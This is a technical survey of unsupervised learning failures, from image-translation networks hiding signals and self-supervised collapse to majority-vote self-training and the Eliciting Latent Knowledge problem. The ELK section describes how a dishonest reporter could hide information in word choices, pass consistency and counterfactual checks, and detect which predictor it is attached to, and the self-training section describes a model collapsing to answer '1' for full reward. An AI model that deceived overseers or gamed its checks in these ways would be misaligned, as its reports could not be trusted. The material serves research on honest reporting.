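The method often succeeds even though many wrong solutions exist. *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, 2017) asks why. For example, a system that turns handbags into matching shoes could instead give striped bags checked shoes and checked bags striped ones, and still satisfy both losses, but it usually doesn't. The paper proposes that the correct mapping is usually the simplest one that produces convincing outputs, and that researchers choose networks just large enough to learn it. It measures a mapping's complexity by the number of layers in the shallowest network that can compute it.

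In their example, both collections are horizontal line segments in the plane. One consists of the points (x, 0.5) and the other of the points (x, 2), with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Infinitely many mappings preserve the distribution. Limiting the network to a single layer of two units rules out the irregular shuffles, but it can still learn two mappings, one that sends x to x and a mirror image that sends x to 1 − x.

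Galanti and colleagues made three predictions:

- With a small enough network, the adversarial loss is sufficient without a round trip.
- Adding too many layers destroys the correspondence.
- Few simple mappings preserve the distribution of a natural collection of images.

They tested these with DiscoGAN, a method similar to CycleGAN. The adversarial loss alone was enough to change the hair colour or apparent sex of faces and to turn outlines into shoes, but not to turn handbags into shoes. To test the effect of depth, they varied the number of layers and used a face-recognition network to measure how similar each input face was to its translation. With four layers, women's faces did not become convincingly male. With six they did, with a similarity score of 0.26, which fell to about 0.1 with eight or more. For hair colour and glasses, the score dropped at ten layers.

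For the third prediction, they trained networks to translate a collection into itself, with an added reward for changing the image. The smaller networks still learned to leave images unchanged, and the larger ones changed the background colour or learned mappings that didn't recover the original image after a round trip. This result doesn't hold for every collection, since Moriakov and colleagues found networks that permuted digits. Digits are easy to exchange because they fall into ten separate groups of similar size.

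Galanti and colleagues also proved that the number of simplest mappings is limited by the number of distribution-preserving maps with up to twice their complexity. Applying one mapping and then the inverse of another produces such a map, much as in Moriakov and colleagues' second statement. The proof assumes that a network's function essentially determines its weights, which Galanti and colleagues could show only for networks with one hidden layer.

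On the circle, a preference for simple maps helps pick out the correct solution only when the points are unevenly spread. The wrong solutions then have to stretch and compress arcs, which makes them more complex than leaving the points where they are. When the points are evenly spread, every rotation is a single linear map, so all rotations are equally simple. The number of layers is only a rough measure of complexity, however. CycleGAN often preserves content even though it has nine residual blocks. Each block adds a correction to its input, which probably favours small changes even in a deep network.

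### When unsupervised translation provably works

Goldwasser and colleagues considered only one-to-one translators and proved that, under certain conditions, a learner can find a good one without paired examples. The candidates must include the correct translator, and the model of plausible target texts must never give a correct translation zero probability. The learner then chooses the candidate whose translations have the highest total log-probability under that model.

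Besides their model of languages about who eats whom, they analysed one in which texts have no internal structure. In this "common nonsense" model, a random share α of all texts is missing both from the correct translations and from the plausible texts, because it makes no sense in either language. Their example is "I died 3 times tomorrow". Let m be the number of source texts available, |T| the number of texts in the source language before the nonsense is removed, and |Θ| the number of candidate translators. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the share of texts translated wrongly is at most of order

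log |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)).

We can see how this works by dividing the circle into 3,600 short arcs and removing a random tenth of them from both collections, at matching positions. The correct translation never puts a point in a gap, but a wrong rotation does so for about one point in ten. The chance that a wrong rotation keeps 200 points out of the gaps is roughly 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in a billion. There are only 3,599 wrong rotations, so almost certainly all of them are excluded. The number of points needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates.

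The theorem makes simplicity a precise condition, since log |Θ| is the description length needed to specify a translator. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of candidates, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee is far from covering real networks. For a translator with 5 billion eight-bit parameters and α = 0.1, the bound on the error would fall below 100 percent only with trillions of texts. The guarantee also does not address how to find the best candidate in a reasonable time. It is mainly useful for showing what makes the problem solvable. The two collections must share irregularities that a wrong translator would violate, and there must be few enough candidates for those irregularities to exclude the wrong ones.

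### Disrupting the hidden signal

Since weak noise destroyed the hidden signal, Bashkirova and colleagues added random noise to F(x) during training, before G reconstructed the input. This made information stored in faint variations unreliable. They also tried a guessing discriminator, which received an image and its reconstruction in random order and had to identify the original.

To measure how much a model relied on a hidden signal, they translated images into maps with a small set of permitted colours, and then replaced the colour of each pixel with the nearest permitted one. This erases faint variations and leaves the visible map almost unchanged. The resulting increase in reconstruction error shows how much information was hidden. They used frames from a video game, with maps that label every object, and aerial photographs with ordinary maps. Translation quality is the average overlap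 with the true regions:

| Method | Game: overlap | Game: increase in error | Aerial: overlap | Aerial: increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.157 | 27.4 | 0.175 | 21.8 |
| with added noise | 0.167 | 9.2 | 0.187 | 12.3 |
| with guessing discriminator | 0.169 | 11.4 | 0.184 | 7.5 |
| Supervised on pairs | 0.337 | – | 0.234 | – |

Both remedies made the reconstructions depend much more on the visible map, but translation quality improved only slightly. On the game images, it was still about half of what supervised training achieved. Hiding information therefore caused only a small part of the inaccuracy in the translations.

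Bashkirova and colleagues also reduced the weight of the cycle loss in most of the modified systems, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the other changes. For the guessing discriminator on game images, they reduced the weight from 10 in both directions to 1.5 and 1, which itself weakens the incentive to hide information. Added noise on aerial photographs is a fairer test because the weight stayed at 10, and the increase in error fell by 44 percent. It is also less obvious why the guessing discriminator should work, because it could not distinguish a perfect reconstruction from the original, even if the reconstruction relied on a hidden signal. On game images, the maps produced by the system trained with it still contained hidden information about road markings.

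Chu and colleagues had suggested giving the extra information its own channel, so that F would not need to hide it in the visible image. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea against a related error, in which a network invents content that the source image lacks. For example, if the target maps contain place names but aerial photographs do not, the adversarial loss rewards a network for adding names. A network can likewise add tumours to scans of healthy brains if many of the real target scans contain tumours.

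StegoGAN separates the two kinds of information during training. When it translates a map into a photograph, a small network marks the features that have no counterpart in photographs. The system removes these features from the generated photograph and passes them directly to the network that rebuilds the map, while added noise disrupts any hidden signal. When the system translates a real photograph into a map, it also supplies such features from a real map, so the network can satisfy the discriminator without inventing place names. After training, it translates photographs without these features.

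On French aerial photographs, 66 percent of the pixels in StegoGAN's maps were close to the correct colour, compared with 15 percent for CycleGAN and 55 percent for the best competing method. In a test where up to 65 percent of the target maps contained motorways but none of the photographs did, StegoGAN added no false motorways. In the brain scan test, all the source scans were healthy and 60 percent of the target scans contained tumours. A tumour detector marked 1.1 of every 10,000 pixels in StegoGAN's translations of healthy scans as tumour, against 21.9 for CycleGAN.

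The separate channel also needs a limit, so StegoGAN penalises the amount of information that it marks as having no counterpart. When Wu and colleagues removed this penalty, the distance between generated and real maps, on a standard measure of image statistics, rose from 77 to 271. The network could then copy everything through the channel and reconstruct the map without learning to translate. The penalty plays a role similar to the penalty on information in a variational autoencoder. Setting its strength requires judgement about which features have no counterpart. Some versions of StegoGAN treated rivers and motorways this way, as well as text.

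### What is enough to single out the correct map

Adding noise or separate channels does not prevent a circle from being rotated, because the rotation is not caused by a hidden signal or missing information. Recent proofs concern the smallest amount of extra information needed to rule it out.

*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) builds on a proof that matching several labelled subsets, instead of only the two whole collections, can identify the correct translation. On the circle, suppose that the first quarter is red in both collections and the next eighth is blue. A rotation that matches the whole collections moves some red points outside the red quarter. A reflection can keep the red points within their quarter, but it moves the blue points to the wrong side of it. The paper also shows wrong correspondences in flow matching, a newer method that gradually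 moves one distribution into another, so the problem isn't specific to adversarial training.

Labelling every image can be expensive, and nobody knows which labels would suit some scientific data. Finding a single matching pair is much cheaper. On the circle, one pair fixes the angle of rotation but still permits one reflection. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) proved in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that one randomly chosen pair is enough to identify the correct map if that map also has a sparse structure. Each input number must affect only some of the outputs, and for every input there must be a group of outputs that have only this input in common.

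The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow for points spread evenly over a square from −1 to 1 in each direction, where the correct translation leaves every point unchanged:

1. Among all maps that match the distribution, the learner chooses one with as few dependencies between inputs and outputs as possible. This excludes maps that mix the two coordinates, such as a swirl around the centre. The learner may still exchange the coordinates or distort each one separately.
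2. Matching the distribution excludes most distortions. Each coordinate can only stay as it is or change sign, which leaves the eight symmetries of the square.
3. The pair decides between them. The eight symmetries send the point (0.3, 0.7) to eight different places, and only one of these agrees with its known partner.

A pair at the exact centre would not help, because all eight symmetries leave the centre in place. A randomly drawn pair has zero probability of falling on such a point.

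Shrestha and colleagues tested the method by translating handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees. With a single pair, the average error was 0.20, compared with 0.60 for CycleGAN and 0.35 for an earlier method that used every digit's label. They then used ten pairs to turn outlines into photographs of rotated shoes. On a measure of perceptual difference, their method scored 0.32, compared with 0.29 for the label-based method and 0.65 for CycleGAN. They say the extra pairs were needed because real images are only approximately sparse and training is imperfect. Their theorem also assumes that the pair matches exactly and that both distributions are fully known.

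They still train a second network to recover each input from its translation, but only to keep the map invertible. In single-cell data, measuring a cell destroys it and matching pairs are hard to obtain. On this data, using a single pair gave a meaningful improvement only when combined with the sparsity penalty.

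## Collapse when the model also produces the target

When a model produces its own training target, it can score perfectly by ignoring its input. The problem arises in networks that learn from unlabelled images, in generative models trained on generated data, and in language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves.

### Matching two views of an image

A network can learn from unlabelled pictures by comparing two altered versions of the same picture, called views, such as two crops with different colours. Training makes the network's outputs for the two views similar, so they come to describe what the views share. But if the network outputs the same vector for every picture, the two outputs always match and the loss is as low as possible.

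Contrastive methods prevent collapse by also pushing apart the outputs for different pictures. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that a network could learn without such comparisons. Their method, SimSiam, passes both views through the same encoder to get two vectors, z₁ and z₂. A small second network, the predictor, then predicts z₂ from z₁. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to improve this prediction, but uses a stop-gradient, which treats z₂ as a constant even though it comes from the same encoder. SimSiam then swaps the views and averages the two losses.

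Chen and He measured what the encoder had learned by training a simple classifier on its outputs for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 67.7% |
| Without stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| Without predictor | 0.1% |
| Predictor fixed at random values | 1.5% |

Without the stop-gradient, the loss fell to its minimum almost immediately and the outputs became constant. Removing the predictor has the same effect because, once the views are swapped and the losses averaged, the stop-gradient only halves the gradient without changing its direction. Training also failed with the predictor fixed at its random initialization, but the loss stayed high and the outputs didn't collapse.

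Chen and He suggested that SimSiam alternates between choosing a target for each picture and fitting the encoder to those targets, as some clustering algorithms do. They acknowledged that this did not explain why training avoids the constant solution.

### Why training can leave the constant solution

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, found an explanation for linear networks. Under their assumptions, the equations separate into one-dimensional problems, so a single number x can stand for a picture. Let x have mean 0 and variance 1. Each view adds independent noise of variance σ², the encoder multiplies the view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The loss is

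½ E[(p w x₁ − w x₂)²],

which is zero for the constant solution w = 0. If training follows the full gradient, w changes at the rate

−[(1 − p)² + σ²(1 + p²)] w.

The bracket is positive whatever the value of p, so w shrinks to zero. With the stop-gradient, the rates of change are

- p[1 − (1 + σ²)p] w for the encoder, and
- w²[1 − (1 + σ²)p] for the predictor.

Both are zero at w = 0, so the constant solution is still a fixed point. But when p lies between 0 and 1/(1 + σ²), even a tiny w grows. The predictions are then too small, and increasing w makes them larger. It also makes the target larger, but the stop-gradient excludes that effect from the gradient. w stops growing when p reaches 1/(1 + σ²), the best linear coefficient for predicting one noisy view from the other.

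If σ² is 0.25, p ends at 0.8 and the loss is 0.225w², so the useful solution has a higher loss than the constant one. Training avoids collapse here because its updates don't follow the gradient of the loss.

The same equations show why the predictor must learn, but not too fast. Without a predictor, p is always 1 and w changes at the rate −σ²w, which leads to collapse. If p jumps straight to its best value, w stops changing and the encoder learns nothing. Tian and colleagues saw a similar effect in BYOL, an earlier method whose target comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. On a small set of images, recomputing the best linear predictor after every batch gave 41 percent accuracy, compared with 74 to 75 percent when the predictor learned gradually.

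The starting point also matters if training uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights at a rate η. Over time this makes w² equal to p², and p then changes at the rate

p²[1 − (1 + σ²)p] − ηp.

With σ² = 0.25 and η = 0.1, a predictor that starts above 0.117 on this curve ends at 0.683, while one that starts below 0.117 collapses to zero. If η is greater than 0.2, the predictor collapses wherever it starts.

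The analysis assumes linear networks and data that vary equally in all directions, but it led to a method that works on real images. Tian and colleagues used a rule based on their equations to compute the predictor from the correlations among the encoder's outputs. On ImageNet this reached 72.4 percent accuracy, compared with 69.9 percent for a linear predictor trained in the usual way and 72.5 percent for BYOL's larger nonlinear one. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) gives a different account, in which part of the gradient counteracts the component that all outputs share.

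### Generative models trained on generated data

A stop-gradient holds the target fixed for a single update. When each new generative model trains on samples from the previous one, the target stays fixed for a whole round. A Gaussian distribution illustrates the case where these samples are the only data.

Start with a Gaussian of variance σ². Draw n samples, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw n samples from that, and so on. The average squared distance of the samples from the true mean is σ² in expectation. The fitted variance measures distances from the sample mean instead, which is smaller by the squared gap between the two means. That gap has an expected square of σ²/n, so the expected variance after one round is σ²(1 − 1/n), and after t rounds it is

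σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

Correcting the estimate for this bias keeps the expected variance constant but does not stop the collapse. If one round raises the variance by 20 percent and the next lowers it by 20 percent, 96 percent of the original variance is left. Random errors like these shrink the variance in a typical run, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling.

The mean also drifts randomly. In each round, the variance this drift adds to the mean's position equals the expected loss of variance. If the uncorrected procedure were repeated in many separate runs, the samples within each run would end up nearly identical, but the final means would vary across runs as widely as the original data, so a single model's output would show little of the variation that had been lost.

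*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that when a Gaussian model is repeatedly refit to its own samples, its standard deviation falls to roughly zero after about n rounds, where n is the number of samples per round. For a model of word frequencies, the time until a word disappears is approximately proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Both processes are slow when the samples are large.

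Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for this kind of degradation. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), their 2024 paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* reports that the rare parts of the original distribution disappear and the models drift towards degenerate approximations of it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the result depends on discarding the old data. When they kept the real data and added each round's synthetic data to it, collapse no longer occurred.

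The Gaussian shows why this helps. Suppose each round adds n samples to the collection and fits the next model to everything collected so far. In round k, the new samples make up only 1/k of the data, so an error in their mean shifts the overall mean by only 1/k as much. The expected variance then falls by a factor of 1 − 1/(nk²) in that round, instead of 1 − 1/n. For n = 100 and an original variance of 1, the expected variances are:

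| Rounds | New samples replace the old data | New samples join the old data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.984 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.984 |

Because the sum of 1/k² is finite, the loss stays below 2 percent no matter how many rounds follow. About three-fifths of the loss comes from the first round, when the model trains only on real data.

After 1,000 rounds, real samples make up only 0.1 percent of the collection in this example. Other models may need a larger share. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an error bound for generative models that holds only if a non-negligible portion of the data is real. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used randomly sampled synthetic data in their experiments and did not determine what happens when a model always generates its most likely output.

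### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Language models can also produce their own targets for questions that have a single final answer, such as mathematics problems. The model writes n solutions to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label:

r(y) = 1 if the answer in solution y is the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

Training then makes rewarded solutions more likely. The hope is that the majority is right more often than a single attempt. *TTRL* (2025) applied this reward to the test questions, which requires no reference answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers from 66.4 to 85.2 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

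In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on three collections of problems and tested it on recent mathematics competitions. At its best, it solved about twice as many problems as before training. On two of the collections, the majority reward did as well as training with correct answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level reached with correct answers, then collapsed while the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with "1" surrounded by unrelated words.

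The reward permits this collapse because a model that answers "1" to every question always agrees with its own majority answer and so earns the full reward.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with the majority reward and four rewards based on the model's confidence. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions per question and the penalty for departing from the starting model. Nearly all settings eventually led to worse results, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

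### From wrong votes to one answer for everything

For a single question, the outcome depends mainly on which answer is ahead at the start. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model gives the first with probability p, and each vote uses three samples. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculated that training changes the log-odds of the first answer, on average, in proportion to

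F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Training pushes p, the share of correct answers, up when it is above one half and down when it is below. A model that is correct 60 percent of the time is therefore pushed towards 100 percent, and one that is correct 40 percent of the time towards zero. At either extreme all samples agree and the updates stop, so both are fixed points. For more than two possible answers, He and colleagues proved a similar result, assuming that the majority answer never changes.

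This explains why models become confident in wrong answers, but not why they improve on questions where the majority was wrong. Wilson and colleagues attribute the improvement to the parameters that all questions share. They found that a question's own contribution to an update accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest comes from the other questions in the batch.

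Label errors do the most damage when they push the model in a common direction. If each wrong label pushes in its own direction, the combined error from B questions grows like √B, while the signal shared by the correct labels grows like B. In five models, Wilson and colleagues found that majority votes and correct answers gave the same average update direction, within measurement error. Flipping 30 percent of the correct rewards at random did not change that direction, but flipping the same share by a single rule based on solution length did.

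Yet these measurements don't rule out a later collapse. In Ding's model, the common error starts as sampling noise and grows during training. The log-odds for question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that question, v is a parameter shared by all N questions, and λ is the strength of its influence. A preference for the answer "1" would be one such shared parameter. Different questions at first favour different answers, so their effects on v nearly cancel. But a small shift in v towards one answer makes that answer win more votes, which shifts v further. The shift grows while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79 on most questions, and shrinks once the model is more certain.

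The result is a race. Each question's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, whereas v receives a contribution from every question. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, and the shared shift has more time to grow. Ding's estimate of the number of questions at which collapse begins is

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is the initial log-odds of each question's preferred answer, and F* is the largest value of F. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial preference of 62 percent, the threshold was about 536 questions. Other values of λ moved it from dozens to thousands.

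Ding also trained small networks to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Networks built without a shared direction never collapsed. Adding a shared output parameter brought collapse back, and when its influence was strong enough, almost every run collapsed. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted individual cases less well. Predictions based on the untrained network's parameters were right 71 percent of the time and usually underestimated the risk. In one group of networks whose initial confidence should have protected them, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

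### Which runs remain stable

The number of questions also has a clear effect in language models. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Training was stable with 32 or 128 questions, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell. They attribute the difference to small sets changing the model less overall. Ding's race could also explain it, since with few questions each one settles before a shared preference can spread.

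A stable run can still reinforce wrong answers. He et al. chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet the model did better on other problems. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a less favourable case, in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on one year's competition questions. Agreement between its solutions rose much faster than when it trained with correct answers, but this did not improve accuracy.

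The starting model also matters. He and colleagues measured how often the majority reward matched the reward based on correct answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this share fell almost to zero within 200 steps, but it stayed above 80 percent for a related model that had already learned from written-out reasoning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that only models specialised in mathematics improved with majority voting. A general Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained nothing until it had further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by supervised training on worked solutions. This preparation is a warm start, like training translation models on parallel text before dual learning.

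Rewarding varied answers is a less reliable remedy. Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often across each batch. The small networks stopped giving one answer to everything, but their accuracy still fell to chance because they settled on a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the task.

An exploration bonus may also fail if it is added after the model has collapsed. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small language model answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with one letter, and in most runs it came to give the same letter for nearly all of them. In one version of the training, a bonus for exploring other answers prevented collapse in a model that had not yet settled on a letter, but it did not reverse a collapse that had already happened.

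Fixing the labels in advance addresses the cause more directly. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority votes from the untrained model once and used them as labels throughout training. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with constantly updated votes. Many stored labels were wrong, but they differed between questions, so always answering "1" would earn a reward only where the stored label was 1.

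Stored labels can't help on a question where the first majority answer was wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses an outside tool to check solutions, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. Shafayat and colleagues also held back 1 percent of DAPO with its correct answers, which was enough to show when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

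## Eliciting latent knowledge: consistency checks that a false reporter can pass

Majority votes substitute for correct answers that would take a lot of work to collect. For some questions, people can't supply correct answers at all, because the model has information they lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to report such information honestly.

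Christiano and colleagues use the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences let a robber take the diamond and put up a screen with a picture of it. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft internally, even though the video doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

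### Two reporters with the same score

People can write reliable training labels only for situations they understand. At least two very different reporters would match all those labels. One, the direct translator, finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond and answers from them. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

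| Is the diamond in the room? | Reliable human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft visible on camera | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a fake picture | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters have zero loss on the first two rows, so the labels don't favour either. If the training data includes a few hidden thefts mistakenly labelled "yes", training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

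Christiano and colleagues tested possible remedies through thought experiments in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a predictor and a false reporter that the method would still accept. They reject a method after a single plausible counterexample, because they want one that works whatever the predictor is like. Their counterexamples show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but they are weak evidence about how often it would fail.

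### Rewarding answers that help another AI

The Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, then held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describe the main ideas among 197 entries. One idea was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, because the human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or secretly stolen. But a human simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video, so its answers vary with the state without describing it.

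The largest group of prize-winning proposals required the answers to be useful as well. A second AI receives the answers and uses them for some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations, and its success determines the reporter's reward. This is a round trip in which the reporter is the forward map, its answers are the intermediate and the second AI is the backward map. A human simulator can earn the reward through its choice of words:

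1. It works out the answer that a person would expect, for example that the diamond is still on the pedestal.
2. It considers several natural ways to phrase that answer.
3. It reads a few bits of the predictor's activations and picks the phrasing that stands for those bits.
4. The second AI, which trains alongside it, learns the convention and recovers the bits.

The reward rises, but the answer is still false whenever the camera hides a theft. If each answer has eight equally natural phrasings, the choice of phrasing encodes three extra bits. A thousand answers can then carry 3,000 bits that a human reader would never notice, in a private code like the spaces after "singe".

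The reporter can also send information through its answers to questions that people can't settle. Suppose the true answer to such questions is "no" 90 percent of the time. An honest answer then carries 0.47 bits on average, while an arbitrary code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often carries a full bit. A reward for information therefore favours the code over honest answers.

Some entrants tried to block these channels by removing variation in wording, or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. The reporter then has to send its message by choosing a whole imaginary world that fits the video. It might encode the activations in a detailed account of the far side of the moon, which no other answer contradicts. Avoiding irrelevant questions would stop that, but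 whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant details open. Even the answer to whether tampering occurred can become part of the code. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that the reporter could compute such an encoding, since doing so may be too hard, and still awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

Another prize-winning proposal uses the reporter to run "what if" experiments on the predictor. The method finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes one of the reporter's answers, then reruns the later calculations with that change. People judge whether the other answers still make sense. A false reporter can pass this test by checking one fixed part of the state for signs of interference. If it finds none, it acts as a human simulator. If it finds some, it treats the change as a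 coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who answers under that supposition. Writing the code takes only a tiny change, so the search for the smallest change selects it, and all the answers look sensible.

Agreement between separately trained reporters is no safer. It can help only if some of them are already direct translators. If training tends to produce human simulators, the simulators will agree with each other. In their section on practical measures, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many different reporters and treating an action as suspect if even one of them reports tampering.

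### Comparing answers across situations

A human simulator handles each situation separately, so Christiano and colleagues also looked for patterns across many situations that would reveal it. In their example, some action sequences have a property X, such as repeated access to one place in the computer's memory. People can see X but don't know that it helps to corrupt the camera. Given X, the predictor assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering and 1 percent to a successful defence, while people would assign 1 percent to each.

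The camera shows a diamond in about half of the cases with X. Since a person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, the human simulator reports each of them half the time it sees a diamond. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video:

| Share of cases with X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
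| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A penalty on this suspicious negative correlation would favour the direct translator. But a false reporter can prepare for the check:

1. It starts with the human simulator's answers.
2. It looks for a property X of the current situation and two events that human reasoning would falsely link given X.
3. It works out whether the false link is positive or negative.
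4. It changes some answers to push the correlation the other way, while keeping them compatible with the video.
5. It repeats this for enough properties to pass the check.

The result can look even more consistent than the direct translator. Step 3 might need only a model twice as large as the human one to find most of the errors in human expectations. This would take a tiny fraction of the compute that seems necessary to compare those expectations with the huge predictor's predictions in many situations.

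Christiano and colleagues suspect that every set of checks allows some way of cheating, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, but they describe this argument as far from watertight. The reporter doesn't know which other situations the check will include, so a false story may have to fit a vast number of possibilities. Answering honestly could then take the least computation, and they didn't rule out a check that achieves this.

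A related idea is to penalise reporters that give plausible answers when attached to many different predictors. The human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with almost any predictor, while the direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. But a human simulator can include a quick test of whether it is attached to the expected predictor, and give nonsense answers if it isn't. This test adds little complexity when the predictor has a short description.

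### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried a consistency check on real language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model reads both, and a small probe converts the activations for each statement into a probability that it is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "no" statement. Without any labels, training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

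[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies it perfectly, so the second term rewards confidence by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. That term alone would accept a probe that calls both statements false:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
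| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS can separate the questions into two groups but does not determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment was more accurate, and suggested that statements joined by "and" could in principle be used to identify the "yes" group without labels.

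A probe that answers "yes" to every question would also have zero loss. To make this harder, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all "yes" statements from the activation of each one, and did the same for the "no" statements. This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.

CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five language models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with correct labels averaged 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA's activations rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This was encouraging evidence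 that a probe could find correct answers that a model didn't output.

### Any feature passes the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss isn't specific to knowledge. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example according to whether it contains the letter k. Define a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

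[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0,

because h cancels in the first term and one of the two numbers in the second is always zero. For 20 questions there are 2²⁰ such rules, more than a million, and all have the lowest possible loss.

Their second theorem covers probes that aren't completely certain. Given any set of answers, we can relabel the probe's outputs one question at a time, replacing both probabilities with one minus their value wherever the probe disagrees with the set. This reverses the probe's answer to those questions without changing the loss, provided that the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does in Farquhar and colleagues' corrected version.

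The theorems show only that such probes exist. A real CCS probe takes a weighted sum of activations, which can't represent every rule, and training may favour some rules over others. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features CCS finds in practice, along with two standard methods that look for the main pattern in the data and ignore logical consistency. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, and the other was k-means clustering. Most of the experiments used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters:

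- They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. All three methods fell to chance, 50 percent, at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and clustering mostly separated the two words instead. CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.
- They replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and not the tone of the review.
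- They described an Alice who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and remained accurate on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate on both.

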